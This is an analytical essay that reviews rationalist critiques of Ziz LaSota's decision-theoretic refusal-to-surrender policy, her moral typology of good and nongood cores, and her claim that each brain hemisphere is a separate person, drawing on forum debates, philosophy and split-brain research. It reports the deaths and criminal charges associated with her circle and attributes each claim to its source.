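# Rationalist critiques of Ziz's decision theory, moral typology and model of the mind

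## Ziz's ideas, the theory they drew on, and the critics

Sinceriously is a blog by Ziz LaSota, who writes as Ziz. Its readers came from the rationalist community, the movement around the forum LessWrong that focuses on clear reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). LaSota argued that one should never give in to coercion, that people are good or nongood according to the makeup of their minds, and that each hemisphere of the human brain is a separate person. She borrowed a decision theory for the argument about coercion from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI risk. Journalists and critics call the people who took up her ideas Zizians, but those people reject the name and do not regard themselves as a group with a leader.

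According to *The Zizians*, by the pseudonymous critic Apollo Mojave, Sinceriously began as a column of advice on motivation and habits and gradually became a platform for Ziz's ethical and social theories. For a while people knew Ziz mainly for Rationalist Fleet, a plan to house people on boats so they could avoid Bay Area rents and spend their time studying. The plan went badly, her posts grew more bitter, and the latest of them accused MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, of sexual and financial crimes.

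Ziz describes the break in *Net Negative*, a post written from memory, mostly about events of 2016. She had started donating to MIRI in 2012, and Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, had advised her to make money through startups and give it away. At a CFAR workshop on AI safety strategy, Ziz asked Salamon whether she expected her to be net negative, meaning that her efforts would leave the world worse off. According to Ziz, Salamon said yes. Ziz then offered to leave the community permanently if two thirds of a panel agreed after spending at least a day evaluating her. The panel never met. Salamon ended by recommending a long course of "circling", a group exercise in which people talk about their feelings toward the others present, and said Ziz would probably not be net negative afterward. Ziz later came to believe an accusation that MIRI had covered up sexual misconduct and paid a blackmailer,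 and she reinterpreted the 2016 conversations as an attempt to screen out a possible whistleblower. The accusation is unproven, and people close to the organizations say its worst parts were invented. One reader commented that the post offered no significant evidence for most of it. The post relies on Ziz's reading of Salamon's manner while Salamon put a hypothetical to her. Ziz replied that others had since confirmed the story.

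### Newcomb's problem and functional decision theory

The borrowed theory answers a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. A player is shown two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the game, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the player's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

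When the player chooses, the $1,000,000 is already either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more in each case. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause, so under CDT the player should take both. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, players who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Players who take both always get the $1,000 but get the million only when the predictor is wrong, so they average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent.

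Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, then its executive director, side with the one-boxers in "Functional Decision Theory" (2017), and they do so without any causation running backward in time. A choice, on their view, is the output of a decision procedure. An accurate predictor has to work through that procedure too, or through a good enough model of it, so the forecast and the choice agree for the same reason that two calculators give the same answer to the same sum with no wire between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence: two events stand in it when both depend on the same procedure. Functional decision theory (FDT) then tells the agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her procedure everywhere that anything runs or predicts it. In symbols:

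`FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]`

Here x is what the agent observes, P is her probabilities, G is a map of what depends on what, and V is the value of the outcome. Argmax picks the option a with the highest expected value E. The "do" operator sets a variable by hand, leaves everything upstream of it unchanged, and works out what follows. The FDT inside the brackets is one node on the map, the output of the procedure, so the formula is not circular. CDT has the same form but intervenes only on the physical act, so the forecast does not change. Under FDT the forecast changes with the act, and one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. Ziz usually writes about timeless decision theory (TDT), FDT's predecessor, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010.

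Prediction also matters for threats, because a blackmailer who can foresee that the victim won't pay has no reason to make the threat. Once a threat has been made, paying may well harm the victim less than refusing, but a policy of paying invites threats. An agent can therefore do better overall with a policy of refusing, even if she would regret it in a single case, provided that her policy affects the blackmailer's decision.

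### What Ziz claimed

This reasoning leads to a policy of never giving in to coercion and fighting back whatever the consequences. The absolute wording comes from a critic, Mojave, who says Zizians hold that surrender is never valid. In Mojave's account, they believe that giving in means having chosen a strategy that others can coerce, while bitter resistance makes coercion not worth attempting.

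Ziz's own words from 2016 are less sweeping. In *Net Negative*, she recounts telling Salamon that she would retaliate socially if Salamon used confidences to push her out of the community. When pressed on how, she said she would probably write a LessWrong post saying that Salamon thought her bad for the world because she was trans. She recalls that half of her was surprised at the threat. But she reasoned that if the right thing were always to surrender, "the right thing would always lose", so deterrence was necessary. This argument refutes a policy of always yielding, but it does not establish a policy of never yielding.

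Ziz writes that at that time she did not really believe in applying TDT between humans, though she felt its pull on at least one question. By Ziz's account, Salamon argued from TDT that letting other people adjust one's values somewhat was part of a bargain in which they adjust theirs in return. Ziz declined to turn against parts of her own mind for such a trade, and called doing so "conspiring with a foreign power".

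The comments Ziz later added under the post are much closer to the refusal policy as critics describe it. She retells Death in Damascus, a standard puzzle in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had the appointment. She also uses a version with money, in which a player picks one of two boxes and the other always holds more. The player either gets $100 and misses $1,400, or gets $700 and misses $800. Someone who reconsiders after each choice will always want to switch. Ziz concludes that the player should decide which loss to accept and then hold to that decision. She applies the same lesson to moral conflict, where she thinks people should work out in advance the lines they will never yield and would die to defend. She considers looking only at "what you can do from where you are" the exploitable habit of a causal decision theorist. She likens the alternative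 to the game of chicken, with the universe in the other car.

Mojave lists "collapse the timeline" among the group's expressions. The phrase relates to how Ziz prepares to force a future choice one way. She imagines living through two timelines in sequence, first the one that her resolve will prevent and then the true one. This readies her emotionally for the unwanted outcome so that the commitment is real. She applied the practice to her decision to publish. She thought Salamon might foresee the move and get rid of her, but judged it better to charge the "machine gun position" anyway than to let fear of it silence her.

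Ziz uses "single good" and "double goods" in *Net Negative* as terms her audience already knows, so the reader has to rely much more on Mojave for the moral typology. In this scheme, a core is the part of a mind that holds its final values and makes its choices, and it is the part that matters morally. Everything downstream of those choices, such as skills and social identity, is "structure". A nongood core gives a person full agency only when her own survival or the protection of offspring is at stake, because a filter blocks it for any other purpose. Sometimes the filter breaks, which produces a good core, capable of full altruism. Each person has two cores, which never change. Someone with one good core is single good and has limited altruistic agency. Someone with two is double good, the only type that can act altruistically with full force.

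Mojave puts about 95 percent of people in the nongood type, 5 percent in single good and 0.25 percent in double good, on the understanding that Ziz "seems to believe" the filters break independently. These figures are not quite consistent. If 5 percent of cores are good, double good people would make up 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent of the population, but single good people would make up 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent. The 5 percent is probably the share of cores that are good, mistakenly given as a share of people. It is safer to read the numbers as a report of how rare Ziz thought goodness was than as part of her theory.

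When Ziz herself writes about goodness, she focuses more on conduct than on broken filters. She claims in the comments that she always does the right thing, even under a threat of eternal suffering, and she holds everyone to that standard: "If you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil." Her values extend to all sentient life. She calls people who eat meat flesh-eating monsters, and in a passage that Mojave quotes, she refuses to let anyone who accepts meat-eating define the word "good". Mojave traces this morality to the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Ziz, answering an unnamed "smear site" that had said the same, denied being a Benthamite and said she had never identified the good with pleasure. She had cited Bentham only to show that anyone who tries at all can foresee moral progress. This is a fair reason to be cautious about Mojave's summaries where they are not accompanied by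 Ziz's own text.

In Ziz's theory, the two cores are in the left and right hemispheres of the brain. Mojave reports that each hemisphere was held to be a full person, that the two may differ in gender and moral type, and that members of the circle gave each one a name. Ziz's were Xalis on the left and Yanrae on the right. Trying to tell the two apart was called debucketing, and its main tool was unihemispheric sleep, in which one hemisphere sleeps at a time. Some animals are known to sleep this way, and Ziz claimed that humans can too. By Mojave's account, Ziz considered herself double good and told almost everyone she recruited that they were single good. Ziz's own comments support the first of these claims, since she counts herself among the double goods when she writes of "other double goods" whom Salamon might have eliminated.

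### The 2019 protest, the deaths and the people who argued back

Public criticism of these ideas began with a protest. In late 2019 Ziz and three others, in robes and masks, went to a venue in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. An invited guest recalls in the LessWrong discussion *my journey to the dark side* that they chained a vehicle across the entrance road while a class of fifth graders was still on the site. The guest says that venue staff called the police, and that about a hundred people already on their way got an email telling them not to come because officers were searching for bombs. A co-founder of the boat project who took part in the protest writes in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character* that it was meant to be "peaceful but annoying", with talks on psychology, off-grid vehicles and how the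 community could improve the outcome of AI, and that the police came because of a false report of a firearm. The two accounts are compatible, since staff could have had good reason to call the police even if someone wrongly reported a firearm. The police found the protesters unarmed and arrested four people.

Mojave wrote the page in response to that episode, with the stated purpose of warning people, especially AI researchers, not to join. It remains the fullest account of the theory by anyone outside the circle, but it is openly hostile and relies in places on unnamed informants. Mojave suggests that the refusal policy explains why the protesters reportedly screamed at the police, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

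Six people died between November 2022 and January 2025 in events that authorities link to people around Ziz. In Vallejo, California, the landlord Curtis Lind shot and killed Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters, during what he described as an attack on him. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with murder over her death, arguing that they had provoked the shooting, and their trial is due to start in January 2027. Richard and Rita Zajko died of gunshot wounds in Pennsylvania, and in June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter with murdering them. Prosecutors say a man charged with stabbing Lind to death in January 2025 is another associate. Three days after that stabbing, the Border Patrol agent David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt died in a shootout in Vermont. Bauckholt's companion has pleaded not guilty to charges connected with Maland's death and could face the death penalty.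 LaSota faces federal charges of possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive, which do not concern any of the deaths. She has pleaded not guilty, and Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that she will represent herself.

The longer arguments about the ideas took place on LessWrong. In 2023 they took place under "A community alert about Ziz", a link posted by Daniel Filan, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum, was among the commenters. They resumed in 2025 in a thread started by Habryka's colleague Ben Pace. Some participants thought Ziz was plainly deranged, while others objected that "always retaliate" was a caricature of her position, which is meant to make retaliation so predictable that no one ever provokes it. *Two hemispheres*, a post only about the brain claim, starts with popular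 beliefs about the left and right brain, on the ground that they "provided a foundation" for the Zizian theory. Slimepriestess, also known as Octavia, defends a version of Ziz's ideas against the critics.

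## The refusal to surrender and the charge of misreading

Written out in steps, the argument for never surrendering runs like this:

1. Other people can predict whether I would yield to coercion or fight it.
2. They coerce only people they expect to yield.
3. So if my policy is to fight, nobody will coerce me.
4. So I should fight every time, whatever it costs.

FDT doesn't support the claims that people can predict what the fighter will do and that they target only those who will yield. Both are assumptions about other people that the theory takes as inputs, like the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. If both are true, it follows by ordinary logic that the fighter is safe. FDT matters when someone has coerced her anyway and she must decide how to respond. Under CDT she considers only the outcomes still open to her, while under FDT she also considers the coercion that her policy prevents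 on other occasions.

The words "whatever it costs" are justified only if the policy prevents all coercion, because the fighter then never has to fight and what she would lose doesn't matter. If some coercion still occurs, she has to fight each time and needs to know how much she would lose.

Ordinary deterrence doesn't require FDT. A shopkeeper who chases one thief so that other thieves hear about it causes them to stay away, so the chase is justified under CDT if the benefit is large enough. Ziz's 2016 argument to Salamon for deterrence also works under CDT. FDT differs from CDT over refusals that do the refuser more harm than any good they can still cause, for instance when no future blackmailer will hear of them.

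### Whether anyone is predicting

Yudkowsky said that Ziz misread the theory as requiring her to act as if everyone will predict her perfectly, even though they won't. Nick Tarleton, a LessWrong user, quoted him with approval in *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, the discussion that Pace started in 2025. Tarleton also quoted others as saying that most situations contain little subjunctive dependence, and that how much they contain is an empirical question.

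Yudkowsky did not repeat the diagnosis in his published comments to the New York Times. In Beam's *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (2025), whose headline goes further than the charges against Ziz, he calls the story "sad". He says early rationalists tolerated weird people, and that some of those who came "turned out to be genuinely crazy and in a contagious way among the susceptible". His comments are about who joined the community and have no bearing on the argument.

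The correction is stronger than it looks, because under FDT even an accurate prediction may not affect what an agent should do. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a predictor who forecasts the player's choice in Newcomb's problem by checking whether the player had a professor who takes both boxes. The forecast might be right nearly every time. But the predictor is not working through the player's decision procedure, so a different output from that procedure would not change the forecast, and FDT says to take both boxes. Most human prediction is closer to this than to simulation. A landlord, for example, judges a tenant by references and by how earlier tenants behaved. Insofar as the landlord's guess would be the same whatever the tenant's policy, FDT gives the tenant no more reason to fight than CDT does.

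Ziz's circle was also unusually hard to predict, and a policy will not deter officers who do not recognize it as one. Beam quotes the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, who recalls that people called the group "the incomprehensible cluster". He also quotes Brandon Cutting, a lieutenant in the Sonoma County sheriff's office, on the strange sounds that the 2019 protesters made under questioning: "It didn't make sense to us".

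One participant in the 2025 thread tried to explain how anyone could overestimate prediction so badly. The participant suggested that in some altered states, which extreme fear can cause, a person's mental models of other people may be less separate from her model of herself. Their choices and hers would then feel closely linked, and someone already preoccupied with threats and blackmail would see far more subjunctive dependence than exists. This explanation is a guess, without evidence from Ziz's own case. A second participant, who had experienced somewhat similar states, doubted it and suspected a more deliberate choice to see things that way. The second participant also admitted to having no idea what the "strength" of subjunctive dependence means, a difficulty that philosophers raise against FDT itself.

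### Who gives way, and at what price

Even if people could read the fighter's policy perfectly, it would deter only those who weigh the consequences before deciding whether to coerce. Several critics have pointed out that escalation doesn't stop someone who isn't acting strategically, such as a man in a rage. An officer carrying out a warrant is a similar case, since the warrant remains in force even if the suspect is likely to struggle.

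Mojave grants that refusing to surrender "can often be a valid way to think about things", but objects that Ziz and her followers apply the idea everywhere without asking who is stronger. When a person can't make the fight bad enough for the other side to back down, Mojave writes, refusing is "a sure way to see the inside of a jail cell" or to die.

The police have reinforcements and their own reason never to back down, because a force that released everyone who fought would face a fight at every arrest. If both sides follow a policy of refusing to surrender, neither deters the other and they fight, and each can describe its own commitment as deterrence and the other's as a threat. Ziz's comparison with the game of chicken has the same weakness, since refusing to swerve wins only against a driver who will swerve.

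Some invented numbers show how demanding the policy is. Let yielding cost 10 and fighting cost 100, and let *p* be the share of would-be coercers whom a policy of fighting deters. Someone who always yields loses 10 for each of them. Someone who always fights loses nothing to those who stay away and 100 to each of the rest, so fighting comes out ahead only if

`(1 − p) × 100 < 10, which means p > 0.9`

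Against an opponent who can inflict a loss of 1,000 in a fight, the condition becomes (1 − p) × 1,000 < 10, so *p* has to exceed 0.99. This is Mojave's point about power in arithmetic form. The policy has to deter a larger share of stronger opponents, who are probably also harder to deter.

Ziz's case for refusal is stronger if yielding invites more demands. If yielding doubles the number of demands, the yielder loses 20 instead of 10 and the first threshold drops to 0.8. If it multiplied them by ten, fighting would be better as long as it deterred anyone at all. A victim whose blackmailer will keep coming back may be close to that situation, so Mojave is right to concede that refusal is often sensible.

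The policy deters only coercers who are strategic and read it correctly. If 95 percent are strategic and they read it correctly 95 percent of the time, the share deterred, *p*, is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, which is barely above the lowest threshold for a fight with a loss of 100. If only 80 percent are strategic, even perfect prediction leaves *p* at 0.8, and fighting is the worse choice. Yudkowsky's objection and the one about unstrategic opponents therefore compound each other.

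The four-step argument also treats refusing and fighting as the same thing. A victim can deny a blackmailer any gain by not paying, without retaliating. If refusing in this way loses the victim 20 in the same example, it is better than yielding once it deters more than half of would-be coercers. The reasoning about prediction supports this kind of refusal far more easily than it supports fighting no matter how much the victim loses.

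Niplav, another LessWrong user, objects that nobody can have "done the math" on these questions, because FDT is not fully formalized. That objection is fair against anyone who claims to have derived the refusal policy from FDT, and equally against a critic who claims to have derived the opposite. But a person facing arrest can estimate how many officers would back down if she resisted without having a finished theory.

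### Conduct that doesn't fit the policy

Mojave and Beam, both outsiders, state the policy in absolute terms. Beam writes that Ziz took an obscure theory to mean "that one should never back down from a confrontation". Slimepriestess denies that Ziz taught constant escalation. A participant in the 2025 thread who had heard Slimepriestess on a podcast noted the denial, but added that she then said something about rebels not being supposed to surrender. The participant couldn't tell whether she was serious, and remarked that rebels who never surrender have either chosen their battles well or are being reckless, unless they are protected the way heroes are in fiction. A rule of choosing battles well and then not yielding would escape most of the objections above, but it would be much less distinctive, because choosing battles reintroduces the weighing of consequences.

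Some critics test the attribution against what Ziz and her associates did. Viliam, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, points out that bail was paid. Bail is money paid under threat of continued detention, so a person who never gave in to coercion would presumably refuse to post it. Beam reports that Ziz made bail in Pennsylvania in 2023 and then vanished, and that in Maryland in 2025 she asked a judge to release her on bail. This looks like someone weighing consequences, which is inconsistent with claiming to live by the absolute rule. But it is equally good evidence for Slimepriestess's view that Ziz never held that rule.

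The other charge of inconsistency concerns the choice of opponents. A participant in the 2025 thread who agrees that animal suffering is terrible argued that a theory that always requires escalation can't explain escalating only against people close at hand, such as a friend's abusive parents, a landlord or a police officer who stops the car, and not against the heads of animal farming companies. The participant added that if the aim was to reduce suffering, trading one's own life for a single meat eater's saves few animals, and legally persuading one person to become vegan would prevent at least as much suffering.

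This argument counts against the idea that the alleged violence followed from universal altruism, but it does little against the refusal policy, which is a rule about how to respond to coercion. Landlords and police officers make direct demands on people, unlike the head of a meat company. The participant offered the argument as partial and thought ordinary human neglect of distant suffering might explain some of the pattern.

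ChristianKl, also a LessWrong user, instead interprets Ziz's dealings with the police as applications of the policy. By his account, she once closed her eyes, stopped responding and let officers carry her out of her home, because she understood TDT to advise against cooperating with them. He thinks starting a shootout to avoid arrest is probably similar, because officers have a reason not to try to arrest someone if trying means getting shot. This is his inference, and he cites no statement by anyone involved in the Vermont shootout, in which the surviving defendant has pleaded not guilty. He is also comparing two very different acts. Going limp risks little and might be worth doing even if it rarely works, while opening fire on armed officers is about as dangerous as a refusal can get.

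### The case against the theory itself

Yudkowsky's correction assumes that FDT is sound and that Ziz applied it to false beliefs about the world. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, rejects the theory outright. Neither he nor Bentham's Bulldog discusses Ziz, but both criticize the reasoning that would lead her to fight after deterrence has failed.

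In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can make a single payment of $1 to stop a blackmailer from revealing an indiscretion that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay. The victim knows that he will never face blackmail again, so refusing would send no signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant once the threat has arrived: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He acknowledges that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

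Defenders reply that Schwarz is considering the wrong cases. A commenter wrote under his post in January 2019 that an infallible blackmailer logically cannot threaten someone who would refuse, and that a merely reliable one threatens fewer refusers than he leaves alone. Schwarz answered that he had meant the merely reliable blackmailer. He agreed that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the person came to face them, and thought CDT usually did better on that test.

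According to another defence, which a commenter relayed to Schwarz in 2020, the person facing the demand may exist only as a hypothetical inside the blackmailer's forecast. Refusing would then protect the real person from ever receiving the demand. Schwarz said he was sure that he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Bentham's Bulldog adds that a simulated victim who cared only about himself would have no reason to make sacrifices for the original.

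Bentham's Bulldog relies on a harsher example from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A player must take one of two boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but a predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in it if she predicted that the player would take the right one. She has left a note saying that she predicted this and that the bomb is there. FDT favors the left box, because a player with that policy saves $100 and almost never faces a bomb. But this player knows the bomb is there and will burn to death by taking the left box. Bentham's Bulldog grants that the disposition was a good one to have, and argues similarly that it can be better to be someone who refuses blackmail and still be irrational to refuse once the blackmailer has written.

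Ziz posed a puzzle with this structure, which LessWrong users have retold. An emperor is about to set his bear on a captive, who has a 25 percent chance of escaping if she dodges among the trees. The emperor wants a good chase and would let her go if he believed she would stand still, so she shouts that she will. He reads faces with 99 percent accuracy, says that she is bluffing, and releases the bear. Ziz thinks she should stand still anyway, and so do defenders of FDT. If the emperor is equally accurate with both types of captive, those whose policy is to stand still survive 99 percent of the time, while those whose policy is to run survive about 26 percent of the time (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25). Yet once the bear is loose, the captive can survive only by running, which gives her a 25 percent chance.

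FDT, read correctly, recommends some refusals that are ruinous when they fail. Ziz's answer to her own puzzle is not a misreading, because the puzzle stipulates an emperor whose forecast depends on what the captive will do. The error Yudkowsky describes is to treat ordinary life as though it were full of such emperors. Even Schwarz's case depends heavily on the stipulation. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only when fewer than one in a million would-be blackmailers will threaten a refuser anyway. Few human blackmailers could be that discerning, and with anyone less reliable, FDT would recommend paying.

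The critics disagree about what went wrong. Yudkowsky holds that better estimates of how people predict one another would have been enough to avoid the error, while Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog hold that the captive who stands still makes a mistake even when her estimates are perfect.

Critics also doubt that the estimates FDT requires mean anything. To apply FDT, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't actually give, and then work out what else would be different. According to Schwarz, Yudkowsky and Soares call this their main open question and don't explain how to compute the probabilities. Bentham's Bulldog asks what a brother or an almost exact copy would choose if one's own procedure gave a different answer, and sees no fact that could settle it. Correlation can't settle it, because FDT is meant to ignore mere correlation.

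It is also hard to say when two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill gives the example of a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign wherever an ordinary one displays none, and omits it wherever an ordinary one displays it. Whether the two compute the same thing seems to depend on what the sign means in that country. A commenter replied that they run the same algorithm with different labels, and that existing work in the philosophy of mind may offer a test for sameness. But such a test wouldn't measure how much a landlord's rough impression of a tenant depends on the tenant's own reasoning.

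Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT yields almost no recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it recommends burning to death. The complaint about vagueness is more damaging to the refusal policy. If nobody can say how far other people's choices depend on one's own procedure, nobody can cite FDT as proof that fighting the police will prevent arrests.

Refusal doesn't require FDT. Schwarz observes that a person with enough pride, who would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit, will also refuse under CDT, and that blackmailers will learn to avoid him too. Ziz wrote of lines that people should die to defend. If she valued not yielding for its own sake, CDT could have led her to many of the same refusals.

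## Good and nongood people, and two persons in one brain

Ziz's moral typology identifies whom to count as an enemy, which a policy of fighting coercion does not specify. She also holds that a person's cores hardly change, so the typology leaves enemies little room to reform. Eli Tyre, a LessWrong user, takes this claim about cores from her post "Choices Made Long Ago" and from the glossary on Sinceriously. On his reading, a core settled what it values long ago, and someone who seems to face a moral choice today is mostly finding out what that core already chose.

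In *Net Negative*, Ziz describes considering whether to help humanity survive or to side with destroying the world before humans could turn it into hell for most of its inhabitants. She chose to help. She recalls telling a colleague of Salamon's that the choice had felt uncertain, but that she was "pretty sure" it had been deterministic, with no significant share of alternate timelines in which she chose destruction. But determinism does not imply permanence. A person whose every choice was inevitable could still become better or worse, because an argument can change someone's values by a deterministic process.

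### Whether people can stop being evil

Tyre thinks the claim about cores makes violence easier to justify. People often hold back from attacking a wrongdoer because he might listen, regret what he did or grow out of it. If his core will never change, there is no point in arguing with him or forgiving him, which leaves deterring him or stopping him by force. The claim still doesn't justify violence, because people with permanently opposed values can bargain and live under the same laws.

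Mojave quotes a pamphlet from the 2019 protest promising that good will destroy hell and "punish all those who would build it". The word "would" fits a theory of permanent cores because it extends the punishment to people who are disposed to build hell but haven't yet done anything. Mojave reads the passage as a threat against nongood people, and more specifically against those who look forward to superintelligent AI but aren't vegan, though the quoted lines mention neither group.

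Slimepriestess, unlike Ziz, holds that a person can choose to stop being evil. On that view, someone who regards meat-eating as an atrocity has good reason to keep arguing with meat eaters. Ziz's post "Neutral and Evil" gives this view some support. In it, she describes an evil person as typically a neutral one who has become better at pursuing goals, and she recommends that readers who recognize themselves in the description aim for "lawful evil" and stay able to coordinate with others. This advice makes sense only if a person's conduct can change while their core stays the same. But if a nongood person can learn to behave decently, the permanence of their core is no reason to attack them.

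Ordinary experience also counts against the idea that values are permanent. A child who loves animals and plans to become a vet may grow up to care mostly about music, and many vegans used to eat meat. Ziz could answer that these are changes in structure, the skills and identity built on top of a core, and that the core stayed the same. But she could say that about any change, so the claim would no longer predict anything.

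Tyre also corrects Mojave's description of Ziz as a follower of Bentham. Ziz's typology supports the correction, because Bentham judged acts by the pleasure and pain they produce, which gives no special importance to a permanent class of good people. Ziz's statement in *Net Negative* that she was not a negative utilitarian, meaning someone who cares only about reducing suffering, is weaker evidence, because Bentham counted pleasure too and wasn't one either. She also complains there that the writer who introduced her to LessWrong "didn't care about good things".

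Mojave has better support for the claim that Ziz gives insects roughly the same moral worth as humans, citing her story about killing four ants in a bathtub. Ziz didn't know whether ants have feelings, but she weighed their deaths as the deaths of four people. She killed them anyway because she presumed that going to work unwashed would do even more harm, given what she thought was at stake for the world.

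### The numbers

Mojave's population figures for the three types are a critic's reconstruction, and they add up to 100.25 percent. Suppose that each core is good with probability *q*, independently of the other core in the same head. Then

`single good = 2q(1 − q), double good = q²`

If *q* is 0.05, single good people outnumber double good people by 38 to 1. If instead 5 percent of people are single good, *q* is about 0.026, and about 0.07 percent of people, or one in 1,500, are double good. Both of Mojave's percentages can be right only if the two cores in a person are not independent. In that case, 2.75 percent of all cores would be good, but about 9 percent of good cores would have a good partner.

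| Assumption | Nongood | Single good | Double good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mojave's figures as given | 95% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 5% of cores good, independent | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 5% of people single good, independent | 94.93% | 5% | 0.07% |
| 5% of cores good, both cores always alike | 95% | 0% | 5% |

Independence is a strange assumption about two halves of one brain. They have the same genes and the same childhood, so whatever breaks the filter in one would often break it in the other. The more alike the two cores are, the more double good people there should be and the fewer single good ones. If the cores always matched, one person in 20 would be double good instead of one in 400, and nobody would be single good. The extreme rarity of people like Ziz therefore comes mostly from an assumption for which Mojave reports no evidence.

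The same arithmetic weakens one accusation against Ziz. Mojave finds it suspicious that she told almost every recruit that they were single good. But if 5 percent of cores are good and independent, only about one in 39 people with any good core is double good. An honest believer who recruited altruists would also tell nearly all of them that they were single good. She would then have to apply the same odds to herself, and would need strong evidence to conclude that she was double good.

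### What could count against a classification

Viliam calls the scheme "blatantly self-serving" in *Two hemispheres*. Whenever a double good teacher and a single good pupil disagree, the teacher can blame the pupil's nongood half, but the pupil can't do the same because the teacher supposedly has no such half.

Mojave describes a similar use of gender. Ziz taught that a person's two hemispheres often differ in gender, which, by Mojave's account, let her tell a transgender recruit that the other half was cisgender, or the reverse. Recruits then had to trust her about a part of themselves that only she claimed to see. The same reasoning can be used to dismiss anything an outsider says. Gwen, an associate whom Viliam credits with inventing unihemispheric sleep, wrote of one man that whatever else he said, "I know what his right hemisphere's bottom line is".

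A theory can flatter its inventor and still be true, so it matters whether any observation could overturn a classification. Ziz wrote that anyone who would do evil in the depths of hell is evil, which implies that one evil act would show that a person's core isn't good. That test would apply to Ziz too, but she would also decide which acts are evil.

If the filter gives nongood people full agency only for survival and offspring, it predicts that they won't make large, sustained sacrifices for strangers. When someone classed as nongood does make one, Ziz could reclassify that person, which would at least take the evidence into account. She could instead attribute the sacrifice to a wish for approval, but then no act of generosity would ever count as evidence.

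A fairer test of the typology would have two people independently classify the same strangers, predict how each type would behave, and check later whether their classifications agreed and their predictions came true. Neither Mojave nor Viliam mentions any attempt at this. In 2016 Ziz asked for a panel to decide whether she would be net negative, but in the typology as her critics describe it, she judges other people herself and they have no one to appeal to.

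### Whether each hemisphere is a person

Ziz's typology depends on every person having two cores. In glossary entries reproduced in *Two hemispheres*, she writes that each hemisphere has nearly all the evolved adaptations of a human mind and that the two "often desire to kill each other". Each hemisphere can be good or nongood, and male or female, which makes sixteen kinds of people. She associates good left hemispheres with consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, and good right hemispheres with "praxis", which she says is very common among animal rights people. Viliam quotes these entries to preempt the defense that she meant it all as a metaphor.

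Viliam starts with the popular belief in a logical left brain and a creative right brain. The main language areas are on the left in over 95 percent of right-handed people and about 70 percent of left-handed people, but the right hemisphere handles intonation and sarcasm and helps keep track of a long story. Exact arithmetic depends mostly on the left, while rough estimation and spatial reasoning depend more on the right. This agrees with mainstream neuroscience. Michael Gazzaniga, a psychologist who helped pioneer split-brain research, came to consider the left-right model a gross oversimplification and to see the brain as hundreds or even thousands of specialized modules.

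Evidence that the hemispheres share tasks refutes the popular belief that they divide the work more directly than it refutes Ziz's claim that each is a nearly complete mind. But the same evidence supports a better objection to her claim. If the right hemisphere had its own nearly full set of abilities, a person could still talk after a stroke destroyed the language areas on the left. Such strokes often take speech away. In most people, then, a person in the right hemisphere would be close to mute, and it is hard to see how members of Ziz's circle learned that person's name and opinions except from the left hemisphere.

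Split-brain patients are the best evidence for anything like two minds. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. When Gazzaniga and Roger Sperry showed them a picture on the right side of their view, which the left hemisphere processes, the patients could say what it was. When the picture appeared on the left, the patients said they had seen nothing, yet they could point to a similar object. In other experiments, researchers gave an instruction to only the right hemisphere. Patients carried it out, then confidently made up a reason for what they had done.

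Viliam replies that these patients typically keep a unified sense of self, and that some smaller connections between their hemispheres survive the operation. More recent research partly supports this. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in their view, aloud or with either hand, but couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. In 2020 Edward de Haan and colleagues reviewed the field and found that the operation broadly disrupts perception and attention but leaves control of action largely unified. They thought there wasn't enough evidence to decide whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. Patients' reports of feeling like one person can't settle the question alone, because those reports usually come from the hemisphere that talks.

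Even if a person has two minds after their corpus callosum is cut, that does not show that they had two before. Viliam compares the case of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century worker who survived an iron rod through the brain and reportedly became impulsive, though historians dispute the details. Nobody concludes that a second, impulsive Gage existed before the injury. The injury made a different personality out of parts of the old one, and cutting the corpus callosum might do the same.

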